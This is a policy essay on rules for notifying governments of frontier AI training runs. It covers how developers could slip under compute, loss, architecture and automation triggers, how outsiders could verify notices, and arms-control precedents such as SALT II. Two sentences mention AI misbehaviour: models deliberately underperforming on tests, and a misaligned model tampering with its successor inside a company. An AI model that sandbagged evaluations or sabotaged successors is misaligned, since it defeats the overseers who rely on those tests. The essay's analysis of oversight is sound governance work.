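Suppose three developers each give 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP as the size of a training run, a little below the EU threshold. The first is an honest borderline case, because it gave its best estimate but the run ends up taking 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's guidelines, in the copy that PPC Land hosts, accept estimates within 30%, and the developer must notify the Commission once it sees that the total is on course to pass the threshold. The second developer deliberately kept its run small and makes up the lost ability another way, which is lawful. The third is lying about a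 run that takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Clearer counting rules help honest developers, and a better definition may catch runs redesigned to avoid notification, but only outside checks can catch false compute figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no such checks in the EU, British or former American regimes, which all relied on developers' own compute figures.

Redesign has complicated rules in other fields too. Chip makers have adjusted products to fit export limits, and states have argued over whether a modified missile was a new type. For compute thresholds, Heim and Koessler rely on smaller training runs producing weaker models. But they make that claim for a given architecture and training algorithm, and a developer avoiding a threshold can change both.

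### Four routes under a compute threshold

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways to get a more capable model without a training run that crosses the threshold. The simplest is to fine-tune a smaller model heavily. A developer could pretrain a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, train it on general data with another 6 × 10²⁵, and call the second stage fine-tuning. If nobody adds the two figures, the model stays under a threshold of 10²⁶. Splitting the training this way probably sacrifices very little capability, because the second stage is effectively more pretraining.

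To tell this apart from ordinary fine-tuning, Pistillo and Villalobos looked for the smallest amount of extra training that makes a detectable difference. In the scaling data that Hoffmann's team published in 2022, loss varies by about 1% by chance, so an improvement has to be about 2% to stand out. By their calculation, that takes (1/0.98)^(1/0.15), or 1.144, times the compute. They would therefore count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute.

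The calculation treats fine-tuning as more pretraining, so it is a poor guide to reinforcement learning, which helped take OpenAI from GPT-4o to o3 with hardly any change in loss. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law blog, also mentions institutions that quickly changed what open-weight models could do by fine-tuning them with modest data and compute.

A developer can also reuse an existing model as a teacher. In distillation, a smaller student model learns from the teacher's outputs. Kickstarting is similar but lets the student overtake the teacher, and reincarnation uses agents from earlier reinforcement learning to speed up the training of a new one. The savings that Pistillo and Villalobos collected vary widely:

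- The best distilled language models in one set of experiments matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute.
- A kickstarted agent needed about a tenth of the usual training steps to match an agent trained from scratch, and went on to score 42% higher.
- Reincarnated agents matched their predecessors with 10 to 15 times less compute, but the saving fell to between two and five times when they had to do better.

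Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at up to ten times for all three methods. They base the distillation figure partly on how much smaller the student models were than their teachers, but a student a tenth of its teacher's size may not keep all of the teacher's ability.

Expansion starts with a small trained model and adds untrained parameters to it. The larger model then needs 20% to 76% less compute to reach the same performance as one trained from scratch. The 76% came from an image model, and the same method saved 39% and 60% on two language models. Even halving the compute would keep a developer under a threshold for only about six more months, at the rate the largest runs were growing.

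The remaining route is to use more computing for each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount cuts the computing needed for training by a factor of about 100. Gains then level off for most tasks, but in mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times the usual amount can cut training computing by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. No other route saves as much in training, but this one requires the extra computing for every answer.

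All these measurements date from 2024 or earlier, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure savings. The measurements are good evidence that avoidance is possible, but a weak basis for writing a factor of ten into law.

### Distilled models and split runs

Developers have good commercial reasons for distillation, which *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes as a way for small, cheap models to perform well without the cost of training from scratch. A company that distils a large model for this reason isn't trying to avoid notification. But Pistillo and Villalobos describe an "incognito" teacher, which a company trains above the threshold and never releases, selling only a student that is below it. Rules that apply only to models on the market would cover neither model, because the teacher is never released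 and the student is below the threshold.

The teacher model can also belong to another company. AI companies complain that rivals distil their models through paid access, without permission. A developer that does this may not know how much compute was used to train the teacher.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses the term "compute structuring" for dividing one run into smaller jobs at several cloud providers. The name echoes "structuring", the practice of breaking up cash deposits to stay under the amount a bank must report. In a split run, copies of the model train on different data and periodically combine their updates. Newer methods need to do this less often. In INTELLECT-1, a 2024 run over the internet, the copies synchronised once every 38 minutes.

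The finished model has still used the full amount of compute, so under a rule that counts total training compute, its developer must send a notice however many sites it used. Splitting hides a run only from someone who sees a single site, such as a cloud provider. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters. If that isn't enough, it suggests lowering their maximum size, though this would make monitoring more intrusive.

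### Ways around the other triggers

A developer that reports loss may be able to choose the test data. Suppose a new model's loss falls by 8% on unpublished code and by 3% on ordinary web text, and the rule requires notice of a 5% fall. The developer can use the web text and avoid giving notice. Fixing the test data in advance largely solves this, provided someone other than the developer manages it.

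If notification depends on ability scores, developers have a reason to test their models poorly. A model that gets few attempts, poor tools or little time will score low, and the developer can use that score to justify a low forecast for the next run. Models may also deliberately underperform on tests. A rule could at least require developers to test as thoroughly for a notice as they do when advertising a new product.

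A developer can avoid definitions based on architecture or training objectives by relabeling what it builds. It can call a looped model a deeper version of the old one, or describe a new reward as another round of fine-tuning. Definitions based on opaque serial depth or the longest permitted task are harder to avoid this way because both are numbers.

A company can avoid a rule about automation by having a researcher approve whatever the AI proposes. EU officials face a similar problem with AI systems used in hiring. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes draft guidance under which an AI output that only prepares a human decision can escape the strict rules, but a specific recommendation counts as "decisive". Under a similar test for research, an experiment would count as automated if the AI recommended it, regardless of who approved it. Time records would also help show whether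 researchers reviewed the proposals. Spending five minutes on each of 2,000 experiments takes 167 hours, so a researcher who approved them all in an afternoon wasn't reviewing them.

Even a standing duty has a threshold, and a company might split itself up to get under it. California and New York guard against this by adding affiliates' revenue to the company's own.

### Five invented runs

Suppose a large company with a standing duty to report carries out these five runs, and people make the decisions except where stated:

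- **Run A** repeats the recipe of a 10²⁶ FLOP model at 3 × 10²⁶.
- **Run B** adds 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning to that 10²⁶ model.
- **Run C** trains a latent-reasoning model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- **Run D** distils the 10²⁶ model into a small one trained with 8 × 10²⁴.
- **Run E** is 2,000 experiments of 10²³ FLOP each, chosen by an AI agent, or 2 × 10²⁶ in all.

| Notice is due when | A | B | C | D | E |
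|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| compute passes 10²⁶ | yes | depends on counting | no | depends on counting | depends on counting |
| compute passes 10²⁵ | yes | depends on counting | no | depends on counting | depends on counting |
| loss should fall well below the previous best | probably | no | no | no | no |
| ability could exceed the best model's | probably | possibly | unlikely | unlikely | unlikely for any one run |
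| the architecture allows much more unwritten reasoning | no | no | yes | no | unclear |
| the training objective changes | no | probably | no | no | unclear |
| AI chose what to change | no | no | no | no | yes |
| the company's regular report is due | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Run A is the least original of the five runs, but it crosses both compute thresholds under any counting rule. At the rate Kaplan's team found in 2020, tripling compute cuts loss by about 5%. Anthropic's old fourfold rule would not have covered Run A, because tripling compute without changing the recipe only triples effective compute.

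Only the architecture trigger and the regular report cover Run C. Run D can go unreported under every definition except the regular report. This gap matters little to a rival, since the student model can probably do nothing that its teacher can't, but it matters more to a government, because a small model is cheaper to run and easier to copy.

Run B shows how much counting rules matter:

| Counting rule | What it counts for Run B | Does Run B require a new notice? |
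|---|---|---|
| pretraining only, as Heim and Koessler prefer, with a threshold of 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | no, it is exactly at the threshold |
| all training so far, with a threshold of 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | yes |
| later training if above 15% of the original, as Pistillo and Villalobos propose | 20%, so 1.2 × 10²⁶ | yes |
| EU rule for a company's own model | part of the same model | no, the first notice covers it |
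| EU rule if another company does the work | 20%, against a threshold of one-third | no |
| California's vetoed SB 1047, for fine-tuning | 2 × 10²⁵, against a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ | no |

California and New York count all of a model's training so far, although neither requires notice before a run. In the EU, a model remains the same model whatever its own developer does to it after the large pretraining run, even if reinforcement learning makes it far more capable. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the one-third figure for other companies.

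Whether the developer must give notice of Run D depends on what counts besides the student's own training. The EU guidelines leave out the compute used to train the teacher but include the compute used to write private training data. If the teacher has 400 billion active parameters and writes four trillion tokens for the student, that adds 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and brings the total to 1.12 × 10²⁵, above the EU threshold. But the guidelines exempt data that anyone can access, so publishing those tokens would bring the total back to 8 × 10²⁴. Few companies would give rivals so much training data to avoid a notice, but one that planned to publish it anyway would not have to notify.

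The guidelines also exempt compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research. In Run E, an agent reads the results and chooses the next experiment. If the agent also writes the recipe for a new model, no human has learnt the lesson, so on a strict reading the whole 2 × 10²⁶ could count towards that model. The developer might regain the exemption by having a researcher read the agent's summary and approve the recipe. The drafters were probably not thinking about automated research when they wrote the exemption in 2025.

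### Closing the gaps

Adding up related runs would cover Run E and heavy fine-tuning, but somebody has to define "related". If every experiment that taught a company something counts, any large developer will always be over the threshold. Shared weights are a workable test, and under the EU guidelines, developers already add up the training behind models they merge. Run E needs a wider test, such as counting all the experiments an agent directs towards one goal. The company could then send a single notice for the whole programme, whereas the treaty text on If Anyone Builds It would require 2,000 reports.

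As first signed, New York's RAISE Act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Run D would cost about $11 million at $2 an hour for an H100, so the original definition would have covered it if its teacher counted as a frontier model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the March 2026 amendments removed the clause.

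Pistillo and Villalobos suggest either covering every student whose teacher is above the threshold or dividing the threshold by ten for reused models. The first option would include tiny models trained on a few thousand answers from a frontier model. The second would lower the threshold to 10²⁵ in the United States, which Run D stays under, and to 10²⁴ in the EU, which it exceeds. New York's minimum cost seems better because it leaves out trivial students without assuming a particular saving.

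A developer that doesn't know its teacher model's training compute would need a default figure. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the EU guidelines already provide one for companies that modify a model whose training compute they cannot know or estimate.

Combining triggers makes avoidance harder if meeting any one of them is enough. A rule that covered cumulative compute above 10²⁶, major changes in architecture and experiments chosen by AI would catch every run except D. Requiring a run to meet several conditions makes avoidance easier. New York's original definition required a model to exceed 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, unless it was a distilled model. A run slightly above 10²⁶ costs about $140 million at $2 an hour for an H100 but only about $97 million at $1.40, so cheaper chips alone could have taken it outside the law. The amendments closed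 this gap by removing the cost condition too, but they opened the one for distilled models.

Legislators could also borrow a general anti-avoidance clause from tax law, which lets officials disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to get around a rule. This would work against a company that divided its training among affiliates for no engineering reason, but it would work badly against distillation, because the developer can truthfully say it wanted a cheaper product.

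A clause based on results avoids the argument about motive. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a May 2024 draft of SB 1047 that covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. That draft would probably have covered Run D if the student kept most of its teacher's ability. But a clause like this again requires someone to forecast a model's ability. The final bill used fixed compute and cost figures instead.

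### Testing the remedies

If developers are avoiding the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, their compute totals should bunch just below it. Without avoidance, about as many runs should fall between 8 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP as between 10²⁵ and 1.25 × 10²⁵, because both ranges are short and each covers a 25% increase. If a regulator found 12 runs in the lower range and 3 in the upper, chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided towards the lower range only about 2% of the time. An effective remedy should reduce the bunching. To measure it, however, the regulator would need compute figures for models below the threshold, whose developers have no duty to notify the Commission.

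A regulator could do a more direct test with companies' own records. It could apply each counting rule to every run that several developers did in 2025 and 2026, then count how many notices each rule would have produced and how many of the runs that later proved important it would have covered.

For distillation, researchers would need to measure how much of a current teacher's ability a student keeps at different amounts of compute. If a student trained with 10²⁴ FLOP kept nearly all of that ability, New York's old cost minimum would be too high to cover the run, which would cost only about $1.4 million.

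An auditor could test whether human approval is meaningful by adding a few plainly flawed experiment plans to the real ones awaiting approval. If researchers approve most of the flawed plans, their approval is only nominal, and the company should report the real experiments as chosen by AI.

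## Which definitions an outsider can check

The evidence an outsider needs to check a notice depends on the trigger. Checking compute requires records of chips, electricity and rented cloud time, some of which other companies keep. Checking loss or ability requires the model and tests that the developer doesn't control. Checking architecture requires the program code, because a file of weights shows the shape of each layer but not how many times the program loops through it. Checking the objective requires the training configuration, the graders and the tasks. Automation is the most awkward to check because the evidence is the company's own log of who decided what.

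### False notices and missing ones

An inspector checking a notice starts with a named run, a site and dates, and the developer has to supply consistent supporting records. None of this is available when the inspector is looking for an undeclared run, which can be ruled out only by accounting for every chip that could have been used for it.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into watching chips at known sites, following new chips until they reach such a site, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. They expect the first two to remain feasible as thresholds fall, while finding undeclared chips gets much harder. New chips are fairly easy to follow because TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and only three firms make high-bandwidth memory.

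### Finding the chips

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It located the buildings for 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites. It attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million chips to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

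Satellite images reveal data centres mainly through their cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, which needs large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower, so such a building stands out. A thousand H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel or a supermarket, and a hundred fit in a shipping container. In a 2025 test, Joshua Clymer's satellite-image classifier found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The 10,000-chip limit rests on that one analysis, and finding every large site does not show how many ordinary buildings the classifier would also flag.

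Sites below the limit can still reach existing or proposed legal thresholds. At 40% of top speed, 9,000 H100s would pass the EU threshold in about 32 days. A thousand would take most of a year to pass it, but only a month to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which Scher's draft treaty bans training. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that an owner actively hiding a site could conceal 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

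Electricity records have much the same limitation. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took roughly 4 × 10²³ FLOP to train by the usual formula. Ansari reports that it used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, which is an average of 150 kilowatts. Millions of ordinary businesses draw power on a similar scale, so a run like this would be hard to identify from electricity records alone.

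Timing a chip's replies could also help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers narrows the area. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer without stealing the key or moving the key to another device. Ansari, who rated 20 such methods in April 2026, considers the software version near-term, meaning it needs engineering but no basic research. One estimate puts the cost below $1 million over several years. The method would work only for chips already registered, and it would not show what they were being used for.

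### Telling training from other work

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and Ansari rates these records as usable today. An outsider could use them to calculate the most computation a run could have used. For example, 30,000 H100s running at full speed for 93 days could do 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the developer reported 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that would imply the chips averaged 40% of full speed, which is normal. But if they actually averaged 50%, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the developer would be billed for the same chips and hours. An outsider could therefore use the records to catch a large lie, but not to tell whether this run exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. The records also don't cover computers that a developer owns.

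Software can identify AI training from its pattern of power use, network traffic and chip activity. Classifiers have done this with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs, of which 200 are AI training, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It flags 190 training jobs and 490 others, so only 28% of the jobs it flags are training. That is tolerable for a first filter. More seriously, the 95% figure comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested a classifier against a developer trying to disguise its work. Reinforcement learning may be hard to spot even without a disguise, because the model spends much of its time generating attempts, which is nearly the same work as generating answers for customers.

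An inspector could avoid classifying jobs by making the developer account for all its chip time. Over 90 days, 100,000 H100s at 40% of top speed can do about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the developer can explain 97% of that, the remaining 3% is enough for a run of 9.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU threshold. A developer with more chips would have to explain a larger share of its chip time to rule out a run of the same size.

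Counters on the chips would give better figures. H100s already have some, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's built-in software. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure counters and another four years to get enough of them into use. If chip makers started now, enough would be in use between 2032 and 2034.

### Replaying part of a run

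Yonadav Shavit proposed a more thorough check in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Ansari summarises the main parts, which would work roughly like this:

1. During training, software built into the chips occasionally takes a snapshot of the weights and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the snapshot changes. The chip stores the hash or sends it to a server that the inspector trusts.
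2. The developer keeps the full snapshots, with the data, code and settings used between them.
3. The inspector reads the logs of some randomly chosen chips. A hash that matches no declared snapshot points to an undeclared run.
4. The inspector picks some stretches of the declared run, repeats the training from one snapshot to the next, and compares the results.

The inspector only needs to check a sample. If 2% of a company's chips worked on a secret run and each logged it, a random sample of 149 chips would include at least one of those 95% of the time. If the developer falsified 5% of the stretches, replaying 59 chosen at random would probably expose it. Dividing the run into 10,000 stretches would keep that replay below 0.6% of the original compute, but for a model with 400 billion parameters, the snapshots would fill at least 8 million gigabytes. The inspector should also replay the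 first stretch, because a developer could leave out months of earlier training by presenting a half-trained model as the starting point.

An inspector who confirms the FLOP count by repeating the training needs the code and the settings, and so also learns the architecture and the objective. This method works best for pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts depend on chance and sometimes on outside software, so the developer would have to save every attempt and its score.

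Chips also round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so an honest replay does not match exactly, and a developer who cheats can try to hide it within the margin the inspector allows. Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud tested checks of this kind on small language models in 2023 and caught all the attacks then known. One check relies on the model briefly doing better on data it has just seen, which helps show whether the developer used the declared data. Ansari still classes proof of training as needing research and development, and Shavit left provably secure and efficient versions to future work.

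### Is the tested model the trained one?

A developer could train one model and give the testers a weaker one. To rule this out, the testers compute the hash of the model they receive and compare it with the hash of the last snapshot from training. Hashing is routine and the comparison takes little time. But any later training changes the hash, so the developer must also declare each round of post-training. Otherwise, the testers can't trace the model they receive back to that snapshot.

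It is harder to confirm that the company later uses the same model on its own computers. Some chips have a sealed area that can sign a statement about what is running inside it. According to Ansari's sources, this works only on single chips, while frontier models need many. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would remove the limit. Similar sealed areas on Intel's processors have had repeated security failures. An inspector could instead put the same questions to both copies, with the same random settings, and compare the answers. That would expose a crude swap but might miss a little extra training.

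### Evaluators inside the company

Physical inspection needs no new technology, and Ansari rates it as ready. Until 2026, though, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a misaligned model could do serious harm inside the company first, such as by tampering with its successor. Apollo is an evaluation company moving into embedded work, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The timing argument is still right, and it also applies to notices, because a tester who arrives only once the model is finished cannot check a notice that was due before training.

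Outside evaluators' access grew quickly during 2026. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The company also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment and workspace. METR took no payment for its autumn study of research speed, according to Bot Mutiny, and the work used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff.

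For that study, according to the passage Mowshowitz quotes, METR saw measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used in each area, test scores of internal models, and forecasts for a future model. That is most of what someone would need to check a notice based on compute or expected ability. The private forecasts are especially useful because someone who has read them can tell whether the company believed what it wrote in the notice. An outsider who tests the finished model can learn only whether the notice was accurate, and a wrong forecast may have been honest.

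Outside reviewers could not settle the question of automation, even with the private version of Anthropic's risk report and a great deal of internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR could say only that it was plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. In its study of research speed, METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several reasonable interpretations.

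Less access gives a much weaker check. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing. Reviewers with this level of access can find weak arguments in a report but have little chance of finding a run that the report leaves out.

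*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people, some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees, and Anthropic can withdraw the access whenever it likes. METR has since published its disagreement over the warning threshold, which is some evidence of independence. But it still lacks the legal authority of the supervisors who work inside banks, to whom Amodei had compared embedded evaluators. An evaluator checking notices needs less power than a bank supervisor because it doesn't have to stop anything. It does need the right to tell the recipient that a notice is false or missing, and a rule requiring the company to announce when the evaluator's access ends.

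Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims and report the results publicly. "We have given notice of every run that required one" would be a good claim to test this way, because a single counterexample would disprove it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the government's new term for AI. According to Mascellino, the accord has four layers. The companies monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board oversees them all. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates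 no legal duties.

The accord had no dates until the companies met the government's AI task force on 3 December. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their controls and, in the White House's words, "will aim" to hold the board committee's first review (quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). No deadline applies to the auditors' work itself (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Anthropic presumably has to do little to meet the first deadline, since it already has evaluators on site.

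None of these commitments requires notice of a training run. An auditor assessing controls during training would still have to know which runs are under way, so governments could add a check on notices with little extra work. The auditor would need permission to share the result of the check.

### Whistleblowers

Employees may be the best source on undeclared runs, because they know about work that never appears in the records an inspector requests. If 50 people know of a secret run and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 39%. With five people, it is 5%. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller sites employ fewer people, and automated research reduces the number further, since no researcher has to know about an experiment that an AI system designs and runs.

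Legal protection should make each person more likely to speak up. California's SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law. It covers those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who only launches training jobs might not qualify. A notification law should cover such engineers.

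### Checking without seeing the secrets

A rival could copy a developer's work from the code for a new architecture, or from the tasks and graders behind a reinforcement learning run, but not from a FLOP count. The code, tasks and graders also reveal the most about how a model might behave. Anthropic treats even compute figures as commercially sensitive, and its arrangement with METR shows one way to handle the conflict between secrecy and outside checking. METR could publish its overall conclusions on risk freely and disclose that Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. A domestic regulator might accept that, but a foreign government probably wouldn't if the judgement came from an American non-profit.

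Technical methods aim to replace some of that trust by revealing only whether a statement is true. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer proves mathematically that its run stayed below a limit without disclosing the figures. Shavit considers such proofs too inefficient for large training runs and suggests a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust, where software checks the secret records and releases only the result. James Petrie and colleagues propose a separate processor in a sealed case beside each AI chip. It would monitor the chip's work, sign statements about the compute or data used, and destroy its secret keys if anyone opened the case. Ansari reports that they are confident some version is feasible but think high physical security could take several years.

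Ansari argues that such devices need only make tampering evident, not impossible, like the seals nuclear inspectors use. That standard is easier to meet, but it works only if someone inspects the devices.

Even yes-or-no answers can leak information. If an inspector can ask whether a run exceeded any figure they choose, each question can halve the range of possible totals, and ten questions can narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. The parties should therefore fix the questions in advance. The questions must also be precise enough for a program to answer. "Did the run exceed 10²⁶ FLOP?" is precise enough, and so is a limit on opaque serial depth, once everyone agrees how to calculate it. "Did AI choose what to change?" is not, because somebody has to interpret the records to answer it.

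### How far outsiders can check each trigger today

The table ranks the triggers from easiest to hardest to check, assuming that the developer admits outside evaluators but no new hardware exists.

| | Trigger | What outsiders can check now | What demonstration would improve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | standing duty | whether the law covers the company and whether its report arrived | a full account of one large company's chip time for a quarter |
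| 2 | compute | the rough size of a declared run, and large sites that nobody is hiding | chip counters that withstand a determined attack across a whole cluster |
| 3 | jump in ability | loss and test scores after training, and private forecasts before it | several years of sealed forecasts, compared with the results |
| 4 | architecture | the code, from inside the company | a sealed program that measures a frontier model's depth and reveals only whether it exceeds a limit |
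| 5 | training objective | the settings and graders, from inside the company | a successful replay of a long stretch of reinforcement learning |
| 6 | automation | logs and interviews, which evaluators interpret differently | two teams that study the same logs separately and reach the same count |

A standing duty to report is the easiest to check because audited accounts show whether a company spends or earns enough for the law to cover it. This advantage is limited, since a report can arrive on time and still omit the run that matters. Compute is almost as easy to check, and its large advantage is that a foreign government that cannot send inspectors can still learn something about it from satellites and chip sales. That government can check almost nothing about the four triggers ranked below compute.

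Outsiders can check a definition based on ability more easily than one based on architecture because anyone with the finished model and an agreed test can repeat the measurement, although loss is hard to compare between companies. This advantage mostly disappears when notice is due before training, since there is no finished model to test. The training objective is harder to check than the architecture because developers change tasks and graders during a run. An evaluator who read the settings in the first week may miss an important later change.

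A full replay test would do the most to improve the ranking. A developer could train a model of around 10²⁵ FLOP with snapshots and logging on, while a separate team tried to falsify the records. If inspectors caught the falsifications without raising many false alarms, outsiders could check compute, architecture and much of the training objective with one method, though they would still have to find the chips.

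## How arms-control treaties decide what is new

Since the 1970s, rival governments have had to agree on which missiles, military exercises and nuclear plants to tell each other about. Their disputes show what happens to a definition of "new" when one side has a strong reason to get around it. Much of the record concerns intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which are land-based and have a range of more than 5,500 kilometres, and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs).

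| Agreement | What requires notice | When | How others check | Who handles disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II (1979) | tests of the one new ICBM each side may have | promptly after its first launch, and again when its design is fixed | satellites, radar, intercepted test signals | a joint US-Soviet commission |
| START I (1991) | any change in declared missile data | within five days | the same, plus inspections and shared test data | a new joint commission |
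| Vienna Document (1990, later revised) | exercises with at least 9,000 troops or set amounts of equipment | 42 days before | observers and short-notice inspections | direct questions, then a meeting |
| IAEA Code 3.1 (as changed in 1992) | a new nuclear facility | when a government decides to build it | nuclear inspectors | the agency's governing board |
| US-Soviet launch agreement (1988) | every ICBM or SLBM launch | at least 24 hours before | early-warning satellites and radar | consultations |

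### One new missile each

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, usually called SALT II, in June 1979. It allowed each side to test and deploy one new type of light intercontinental ballistic missile. A missile was new if it differed from all those flight-tested by 1 May 1979 in its number of stages or its type of propellant (liquid or solid). It was also new if its length, largest diameter, launch weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5%. Throw-weight is roughly the combined weight of the warheads, the device that aims and releases them, and any decoys.

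The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986) recounts that the Carter administration first proposed banning all new types. The Soviets refused, and the compromise allowed America's planned MX missile. Ralph Earle, who helped negotiate the treaty, later called the restriction only "a gesture" towards the limits on quality that Washington had wanted.

Engineers keep changing a missile while they develop it, so the treaty also had to specify when the new type's design became final. The number of stages and the propellant could not change after the first launch. Size and weight could change until the 25th launch, or the last launch before deployment if that came earlier. After that, a change of more than 5% was a breach. To prevent a sudden switch at the end, the measurements from the last twelve launches up to that point could not differ from one another by more than 10%. Each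 side had to notify the other of the date of the first launch and the date when the design became final.

A similar rule could work for a training run that changes as it goes along. A developer would declare the broad design at the start and report the details at an agreed point. Any large change after that would require a new notice.

### The SS-25

In 1982 the Soviet Union began testing a missile that NATO called the SS-24, and declared it as the one new type it was allowed. Early in 1983 it started testing another, the SS-25, which a truck could carry. Moscow called it a modernised SS-13, a single-warhead missile from the 1960s. The American government estimated that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50% more than the SS-13's, ten times the permitted difference. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the old missile and overestimated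 the new one.

For Akhromeyev to be right, the American estimates had to be badly wrong. If both were wrong by the same percentage, the SS-25's true throw-weight would have to be 18% below the estimate and the SS-13's 18% above it, since 1.5 × 0.82/1.18 is about 1.04. Those would be large errors, but the Soviets did not disclose specifications, so American analysts had to rely on watching test flights and intercepting the data that missiles radioed to the ground. In a closer case, much smaller errors would have mattered. If analysts overestimated one of two identical missiles by 3% and underestimated the other by 3%, the missiles would look 6% apart and one would count as new.

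The Soviets also encoded much of the test data. SALT II banned encoding only where it impeded verification, and American officials admitted that deciding whether it did was a "judgment call". According to *SALT Shakers*, a press article from the time, the clause was vague because both sides wanted to keep the right to encode. A more specific limit would also have revealed what American intelligence could pick up. Reagan administration officials told the Post that the encoding was heaviest on the SS-25, the missile whose measurements mattered most.

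The United States also argued that if the SS-25 was an existing type, it broke a different SALT II rule. The treaty prohibited testing an existing type of single-warhead missile with a warhead that made up less than half of its throw-weight, since the spare capacity could carry more warheads later.

Neither argument persuaded the Soviets. In June 1985, the official news agency Tass insisted that no second new type existed (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*). That October, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger confirmed in a speech that deployment had begun and called it an "unquestionable violation" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Missile Violates Ban, U.S. Charges*). Moscow denied the charge (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Spokesman Denies Violations of SALT II Pact*). American diplomats pursued the treaty disputes in the joint commission, and *NSDD 202*, a directive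 from President Reagan, records that he told Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva of his concerns about Soviet compliance. By June 1986, the Soviets had deployed 72 SS-25s. Reagan had just announced that the United States would exceed SALT II's numerical limits, citing the missile as one of his reasons.

Soviet figures eventually supported the American side. In the data exchanged for START I in 1991, the Soviet Union gave the SS-13's throw-weight as 600 kilograms and the SS-25's as 1,000, a difference of 67%. START I measured throw-weight in its own way, so this is not quite the comparison SALT II required, but the difference is far more than 5%. The argument would probably have been much shorter if the two sides had exchanged such figures in 1979, but SALT II's agreed database covered only the numbers of weapons each side had.

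### START I's longer list

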